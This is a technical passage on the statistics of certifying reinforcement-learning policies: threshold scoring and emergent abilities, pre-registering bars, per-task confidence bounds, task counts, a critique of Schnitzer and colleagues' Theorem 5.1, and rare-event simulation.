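A threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities" of language models, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as capabilities absent in smaller models that appear suddenly beyond a certain size or amount of computation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement when they plotted the same results with continuous measures, but accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

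Suppose an answer has ten words, counts as correct only if all ten are right, and has independent errors. If the chance of getting each word right rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.006 to 0.03, 0.11, 0.35 and 1. Most of that increase comes in the last step. Setting a bar of 0.5 on the chance of a correct answer makes the change look even sharper, because the first four values fail and the last one passes.

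The later evidence is mixed. Du and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of multiple-choice questions in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during training, fell below a certain level. Their plots show performance against this loss, not model size, so they don't show that a slightly larger model will suddenly gain an ability.

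*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models were trained from different random starting points, their scores on addition problems fell into two clusters, one high and one low. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure based on the model's largest error on any part of the answer. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, in which no benchmark showed a sharp transition.

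A jump under threshold scoring, including a jump in S(B), is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change, but it doesn't prove that the change was gradual either. For example, if J rises from 0.89 to 0.91 on every task, S(0.9) goes from 0 to 1 even though the policy has barely improved. Publishing both curves would show this. The developer would still have to repeat the training to find out whether another run of the same method would end up in a good cluster or a bad one.

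### Choosing the bar after seeing the results

When two policies' curves cross, whoever sets the bar can choose which policy comes out ahead. In the corridor example, the seller of the steady policy can set the bar at 0.5, and the seller of the corridor policy can set it at 0.7. Each could then accurately report that its own policy did better.

Two equally good policies will usually appear to differ at some bar. Suppose J follows the same continuous distribution for both, and a tester tries each on a separate set of 100 tasks. If the tester fixes the bar at the median beforehand, the chance that the first policy leads by at least ten percentage points is about 9%. If its seller can look at both curves and choose the most favourable bar, the chance rises to about 37%.

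The remedy is to fix B, and preferably the rule for picking a winner, before anyone sees the results. A tester could record both with a third party, along with the number of rollouts per task. A tester who names ten bars beforehand but reports only the most favorable one keeps much of the advantage of choosing the bar after seeing the results. A bar derived from the test data can be legitimate if the rule for deriving it is fixed in advance and the statistical guarantee accounts for it, as in the drone method of Schnitzer and colleagues.

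Even if the bar is fixed before the test, a seller who has already run private tests knows roughly where the curves cross and can propose a favourable bar. This is another reason to derive the bar from the application's needs. Announcing the bar early also gives developers more time to train for that exact level. The buyer could keep the bar secret until the test, but then honest developers wouldn't know what the application needs. It is usually better to announce the bar, test on held-out tasks and publish the whole curve.

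## Estimating the share from limited tests

With only a few rollouts per task, counting the tasks on which the policy's average score reaches the bar gives a biased estimate of S(B). Suppose J is 0.9 on every task and the bar is 0.85, so that S(B) is 1. With ten rollouts per task, the chance of eight or fewer successes is about 26%, so the policy seems to fall below the bar on about 26% of tasks. Testing more tasks makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

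The count can also be too favourable. If J is 0.8 on every task, S(B) is 0, but with ten rollouts the policy seems to pass on 38% of tasks. No fixed correction works in both cases, because the error depends on how many tasks lie just above and just below the bar.

A certificate is a statement, with confidence 1 − δ, that S(B) is at least 1 − ε. It has to allow for uncertainty from both the limited number of rollouts on each task and the limited number of tasks.

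### A lower bound for each task

A careful tester compares a lower confidence bound, rather than the average score, with the bar. The bound is calculated from the rollouts so that it lies above the true J with probability at most β, which the tester chooses. A bound that lies above J is invalid.

When each rollout either succeeds or fails, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934. Suppose s of m rollouts succeed. The method rules out every value of J so low that s or more successes would have had a probability below β, and the bound is the lowest value that remains. If all m rollouts succeed, this is the value for which J^m = β, so

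lower bound = β^(1/m)

With β = 0.0001 and 100 successes in 100 rollouts, the lower bound on the success probability is 0.912, the highest that 100 rollouts can establish. A lower bound of 0.99 requires 917 rollouts without a failure, or 1,171 with one failure.

Vincent and colleagues note that no method can improve on this bound without adding artificial randomness. They also list several popular formulas that don't guarantee their stated confidence. One of these, the Wald interval, is the observed success rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After 100 successes in 100 rollouts, the estimated error is zero, so the formula puts J at exactly 1.

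For returns on a scale from a to b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound:

lower bound = average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/β) / 2m)

It assumes the worst about how much returns vary. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance V instead:

lower bound = average − √(2V ln(2/β) / m) − 7(b − a) ln(2/β) / (3(m − 1))

A third method, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, replaces a fraction of the highest observed returns with the lowest possible return and then averages the results.

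Suppose a robot's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 50, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If the observed returns match this curve and β is 0.0001, the lower bounds are roughly:

| Method | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 585 | 732 |
| DKW | 601 | 736 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 544 | 770 |

The Bernstein bound is the worst with 100 rollouts because its last term, which doesn't depend on the variance, is still large. Schnitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern with their simulated walking robots, where DKW was often the best choice with few rollouts and Bernstein with many. A tester should settle on a method beforehand, because picking the highest of several bounds for each task makes an invalid bound more likely.

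All these methods need rollouts that end. If a task never ends, the tester can stop after h steps and subtract the largest discounted loss that could still follow from the return so far. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of at least −1 per step, the amount subtracted is about 37 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000.

### How many tasks

Now suppose the tester knows J exactly on each of n tasks, and the policy reaches the bar on all of them. If its risk were above ε, the chance of this result would be less than (1 − ε)^n. The result is therefore strong enough for a certificate once (1 − ε)^n is at most δ, which requires

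n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| To certify that S(B) is at least | With 95% confidence | With 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 tasks | 90 tasks |
| 99% | 299 tasks | 459 tasks |

Raising the certified share from 95% to 99% takes about five times as many tasks, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest tasks, but it rejects many good policies. A policy with a true share of 98% would pass all 59 tasks only 30% of the time. The tester could instead allow one failure in 93 tasks or two in 124, with the same 95% guarantee. Allowing two failures raises this policy's chance of passing to 55%. The tester has to choose the plan before the test, because starting with 59 tasks and adding more after each failure gives a bad policy several chances to be approved.

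Vincent and colleagues stress that choosing the best of several tested policies also requires a correction. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of policies. With 20 policies, certifying a share of 95% with 99% confidence would then take 149 tasks without a failure instead of 90. Testing only the chosen policy on new tasks avoids the need for this correction.

### Combining the two

The short argument below covers both uncertainties at once. It doesn't come from any of the papers named in this section, so it is given in full.

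Fix B, β and the number of rollouts per task before the test. Let q be the probability that the lower bound on a newly drawn task reaches B. On tasks where J is at least B, this happens with probability at most 1. On tasks where J is below B, it happens only if the bound is invalid, so with probability at most β. Therefore

q ≤ S(B) + β(1 − S(B))

and rearranging gives

S(B) ≥ (q − β) / (1 − β)

The tester doesn't know q, but can treat each task as a trial that succeeds if its lower bound reaches B. The Clopper–Pearson method, applied to tasks instead of rollouts, then gives a lower limit on q with confidence 1 − δ. If all 200 of 200 tasks succeed and δ is 0.01, the lower limit on q is 0.01^(1/200), or about 0.977. With β = 0.0001, the lower limit on S(B) is also about 0.977, almost the same as if the tester knew J on each of the 200 tasks.

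The formula also shows that β doesn't have to be tiny. The table gives the number of failure-free rollouts each task needs to reach a bar of 0.99, and the share the tester can then certify from 200 such tasks.

| β | Rollouts per task | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 917 | 0.977 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 0.977 |
| 0.05 | 299 | 0.976 |

Accepting a 5% chance of an invalid bound on each task cuts the number of rollouts needed by two thirds and lowers the certified share by about 0.001.

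The lack of rollouts affects q instead. Suppose J is 0.95 on every task, the bar is 0.9 and the tester can run 100,000 rollouts. With 1,000 tasks, 100 rollouts each and β = 0.0001, a task passes only with a perfect score, so about 0.6% of tasks pass. Raising β to 0.05 increases this to 44%. With 100 tasks and 1,000 rollouts each, 934 successes are enough even at β = 0.0001, and about 99% of tasks pass. If 99 out of 100 pass, the certified share is 0.935. A tester with a fixed number of rollouts therefore needs a rough idea of how far J usually is from the bar. If J is far above the bar on most tasks, it is better to run a few rollouts on each of many tasks.

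When J exactly equals the bar on a task, adding rollouts does not help, because a lower bound reaches the true J with probability at most about β. A developer who trains a policy to perform at exactly 0.90 would raise S(0.90) but gain almost nothing in a test of this kind.

The guarantee applies to one threshold chosen beforehand. To certify the share at every threshold, the tester can divide δ by n + 1, here 201. If all 200 tasks clear a threshold, the certified share there falls from 0.977 to about 0.952, but the certified shares at all thresholds then hold simultaneously with 99% confidence. The tester can therefore choose a threshold after seeing the results without invalidating the guarantee.

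### The published theorem

Theorem 5.1 in the 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues gives a different way to obtain a certificate. The tester calculates a lower bound for each of n tasks, then counts the number of bounds below B, written k(B). The other n − k(B) bounds are at or above B.

Some of the remaining bounds may be invalid, so the theorem introduces a number K and asks for at least K of them to be valid. If they are, the policy truly reaches B on at least K of the sampled tasks and falls short on at most n − K. Writing Bin(n, p) for the number of successes in n independent trials with probability p, the certified risk ε is the solution of

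Pr[Bin(n − k(B), 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

This is the paper's equation (6). The first term is the chance that at least K of the remaining bounds are valid. Subtracting 1 − δ/(n + 1) from it leaves the error allowance for the sampling of tasks. The right-hand side is the chance of seeing so few failing tasks if the true risk were ε. A computer can use bisection to find the ε that makes the two sides equal.

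The program solves the equation for every possible K and keeps the smallest ε. Because this choice depends on the data, the theorem divides δ among the n + 1 possible values of K.

If 200 tasks all have lower bounds above B, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the first term must be at least 1 − 0.01/201, or about 0.99995.

- With K = 200, it is 0.9802, so there is no solution.
- With K = 199, it is 0.99980, which is still too low.
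- With K = 198, it is 0.9999987, and solving the equation gives ε = 0.0715.

Lower values of K give a larger ε, so the certified share is 0.928. The elementary bound gives 0.977 from the same data. About half of the difference comes from dividing δ by 201, which would lower the share to 0.952 even if every bound were valid. The rest comes from allowing for two invalid bounds. Allowing for invalid bounds lowers the elementary bound's share much less, because that method doesn't involve counting them among the sampled tasks.

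The proof also has a gap when k(B) is above 0. It assumes that each remaining bound is valid with probability at least 1 − β. But if J is below B on a task, that task's bound can remain only if it is invalid. Leaving out the low bounds therefore raises the proportion of invalid bounds among the rest.

As an extreme example, suppose J is just below B on all of 1,000 tasks, β is 0.2, and 200 of the bounds come out above B. All 200 are invalid and S(B) is 0, yet the equation would give a certified share of more than 5%. The remedy is to allow for invalid bounds among all n tasks by replacing the first term with the probability that at most n − k(B) − K of n bounds are invalid. With the very small β that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend, about δ/n, this replacement changes little at bars that most tasks clear and nothing at bars that all tasks clear.

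### The drone and the scenario approach

The theorem builds on the method of the earlier drone paper, in which Schnitzer and colleagues use the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation under randomly drawn constraints. Here the problem is to find the highest threshold that the policy meets on every sampled task. The solution is the lowest J in the sample, and the theory gives an upper bound on the chance that a new task has a lower J. Schnitzer and colleagues extended the approach to cases where the tester has only lower bounds on J, each of which may be invalid.

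They sampled 600 environments for most of their benchmarks, using half to train the policy and half to test it. They ran up to a million rollouts in each environment and counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. From these counts, they calculated a range for every transition probability. They used the lowest J consistent with all the ranges as the lower bound for that environment.

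For the drone, the lowest true J among the 300 test environments was 0.7110 and the lowest lower bound was 0.7100, so a million rollouts had removed nearly all the uncertainty within environments. The difference was larger for the vehicle with two unreliable channels, where the lowest true J was 0.7854 and the lowest lower bound was 0.7767.

The drone's certified risk of 2.7% is nine times the 0.3% observed in new environments, but most of this difference is expected. If J varies continuously, the share of new tasks below the lowest of 300 sampled values averages 1/301, or about 0.3%. The share could be much higher for an unlucky sample, and allowing for this with 99% confidence raises the limit to 1.5% even when J is known exactly. The rest of the certified risk allows for invalid bounds on J. Solving the paper's equation gives 2.2% if one bound may be invalid and about 2.8% if two may be,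 so the published figure seems slightly higher than necessary.

The risk limit depends on the number of test environments, the confidence levels and the number of results the user disregards, but not on the size of the model. It was 2.7% for all five benchmarks with 300 test environments, and 5.5% for a network protocol with 150.

The certificate is proportionally closer to the truth when the user disregards the ten worst results (7.5% certified against 5.7% observed), because the eleventh-lowest value in a sample is more stable than the lowest. The user has to decide how many results to disregard before the test, so they can also calculate the best K then. The 2025 method therefore doesn't have to divide δ as the 2026 theorem does.

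### Tests on walking robots and coloured zones

Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 experiments use four families of tasks. In BridgeWorld, a grid world with two slippery bridges, they tested two fixed policies on 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. For the walking robots Cheetah and Walker, they multiplied the robot's mass and size by random factors between about 0.37 and 2.7, and included these factors in the policy's observations. In the fourth family, Zones, a robot has to visit some coloured zones and avoid others.

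For the last three, they varied the amount of data from 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each to 200 tasks with 1,000 each. They set β to 0.0001 and δ to 0.01 throughout, and repeated each test ten times with new tasks. As a reference, they estimated the true curve of S from ten million rollouts per family.

The certified curves stayed below the reference curves in every family and came closest to them at thresholds that the policy reaches on most tasks. More rollouts raised the lower bounds, which moved the certified curve to the right. Adding tasks moved the curve up and made its steps smaller. Calculating a certificate for one threshold took less than 0.02 seconds on average.

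Testing on only a few tasks limits the share that a method can certify, however good the policy is and however many rollouts it gets. The table gives the highest share each method can certify with these values of β and δ, rounded down.

| Tasks | Theorem 5.1 | Elementary bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.954 |
| 200 | 0.928 | 0.977 |

A buyer who requires a share of 95% could never establish it using the theorem with 200 tasks, but could using the elementary bound with 100.

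The experiments are good evidence that the certificates are informative, but weak evidence about the confidence level. The published curves are averages over ten repeats, so an individual certificate could have been too high without this being visible. Even without averaging, a method that was wrong 10% of the time would have a 35% chance of making no mistakes in ten independent repeats. The case for 99% confidence therefore depends on the proof, so the gap at k(B) above 0 is worth repairing.

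Vincent and colleagues tested confidence more directly, though for single rollouts. For each of four measures, they calculated a bound from 100 rollouts, repeated this 1,000 times and compared the bounds with an estimate from 10,000 rollouts. They allowed an error rate of 20%, which is high enough to check with 1,000 repeats, and the bounds stayed within it for all four measures.

Schnitzer and colleagues also compared their two methods on BridgeWorld, using the same tasks and rollouts. The 2026 method gave higher certified shares, and its advantage grew on a larger grid. The older method has to split β among all the unknown transition probabilities. The drone model has 86,912 transitions, so if all were unknown and β were 0.0001, each range could have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the true value, which makes the ranges wide. The newer method uses only each rollout's score,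 so it doesn't have to split β this way, however large the model is.

The older method can still be useful for small models with a known structure. It can pool data from transitions that share the same unknown probability, and it can handle scores that might fall after the tester stops watching. The comparison covers only two grids of one type, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare on a model with many shared probabilities.

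### What other guarantees cover

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees of safe behaviour on new tasks from the same distribution, under several definitions of safety. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, its analysis assumes that the tester knows J exactly on each sampled task. This is reasonable for a small, fully specified model, or for a deterministic simulation that needs only one rollout per task. For a physical robot, the assumption leaves out the rollout uncertainty.

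Vincent and colleagues treat the cost of a whole rollout as one random number and bound its mean, its quantiles, its tail average or the probability of failure. If every rollout uses a newly drawn task, their failure bound limits the probability that a rollout on a randomly drawn task fails, but it can't distinguish a policy that sometimes fails on every task from one that always fails on a few. They assume that the simulator matches reality, then extend the bounds to cases where the mismatch has a known limit.

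Another approach, PAC-Bayes, gives guarantees for a policy whose parameters are drawn at random. The developer starts with a probability distribution over parameters, the prior, and uses data to choose a second one, the posterior. The bound on the average loss is the observed average loss plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions. This bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the developer can use the same data to choose the policy and to certify it, whereas the methods above need fresh test tasks to certify a policy.

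In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of this kind that allows for dependence between successive steps of a rollout. Its penalty depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current state. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, calculates the bound during training and uses it to guide exploration. They report informative bounds and competitive performance on several simulated control tasks.

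Zitouni and colleagues bound the expected return in a single environment. Their result could in principle supply the lower bound for one task, but covering new tasks would require a further step. A bound on the average of J over many tasks comes closer to a bound on S(B), but the bound it implies is usually weak. For example, if a method guarantees an average success probability of at least 0.97 over tasks, this implies only that at least 70% of tasks reach a bar of 0.9.

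### Very rare failures

Direct sampling becomes impractical when the tolerated risk is tiny. With no failures in n tasks, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, so showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million tasks. By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need nearly five and a half years to drive that long.

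Rare-event simulation tries to reduce this cost by deliberately producing more failures. In one form, importance sampling, the tester draws tasks from a distribution G that favours difficult ones, and then corrects for the change:

R(B) = the average, over tasks drawn from G, of [D(M)/G(M) if J < B, otherwise 0]

D(M) and G(M) are the probabilities of task M under the two distributions. If a task is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

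Suppose dangerous winds occur on one day in 10,000, and a drone's policy falls below the threshold on half of those days and on no others. The risk is 0.00005. A tester who simulates 1,000 dangerous days finds about 500 failures and can estimate the risk to within about 3%. Sampling days at random would take about 20 million days to reach the same precision.

To get this saving, the tester has to know how likely the dangerous tasks are in use. If dangerous winds occur on one day in 5,000, twice as often as assumed, the true risk is twice the estimate. For warehouses, where nobody can write down the task distribution, the tester would first have to build a model of it, and the estimate would be only as accurate as that model. The simulator also has to be accurate in extreme conditions, for which there is usually the least real data.

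The tester also has to know which conditions the failures occur in. If the policy never fails on 1,000 simulated calm days, its risk on calm days could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which is 60 times the estimated total. The calculation above gives a precise estimate of the failures in dangerous winds, but it can certify the policy for all days only if something else, such as a proof about the flight controller, rules out failures in calm weather.

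Splitting is another form, for cases where the tester can't say in advance which tasks are dangerous. The tester starts with ordinary tasks, keeps the 10% with the lowest J, and generates new tasks similar to those. Repeating this six times reaches tasks with a J so low that only one in a million ordinary tasks would score as badly. With 1,000 tasks per stage and independent errors, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million tasks to match that.

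The probabilities are right only if the new tasks at each stage follow D restricted to tasks at least that difficult, so this method also needs a model of D. The tester has to estimate J closely enough at every stage to sort the tasks correctly, which can take many of the tests that splitting would otherwise save. Splitting also works only if J falls gradually as tasks get closer to one where the policy fails. If a policy fails completely in one particular crosswind and flies well in every similar one, the stages may never reach that crosswind.
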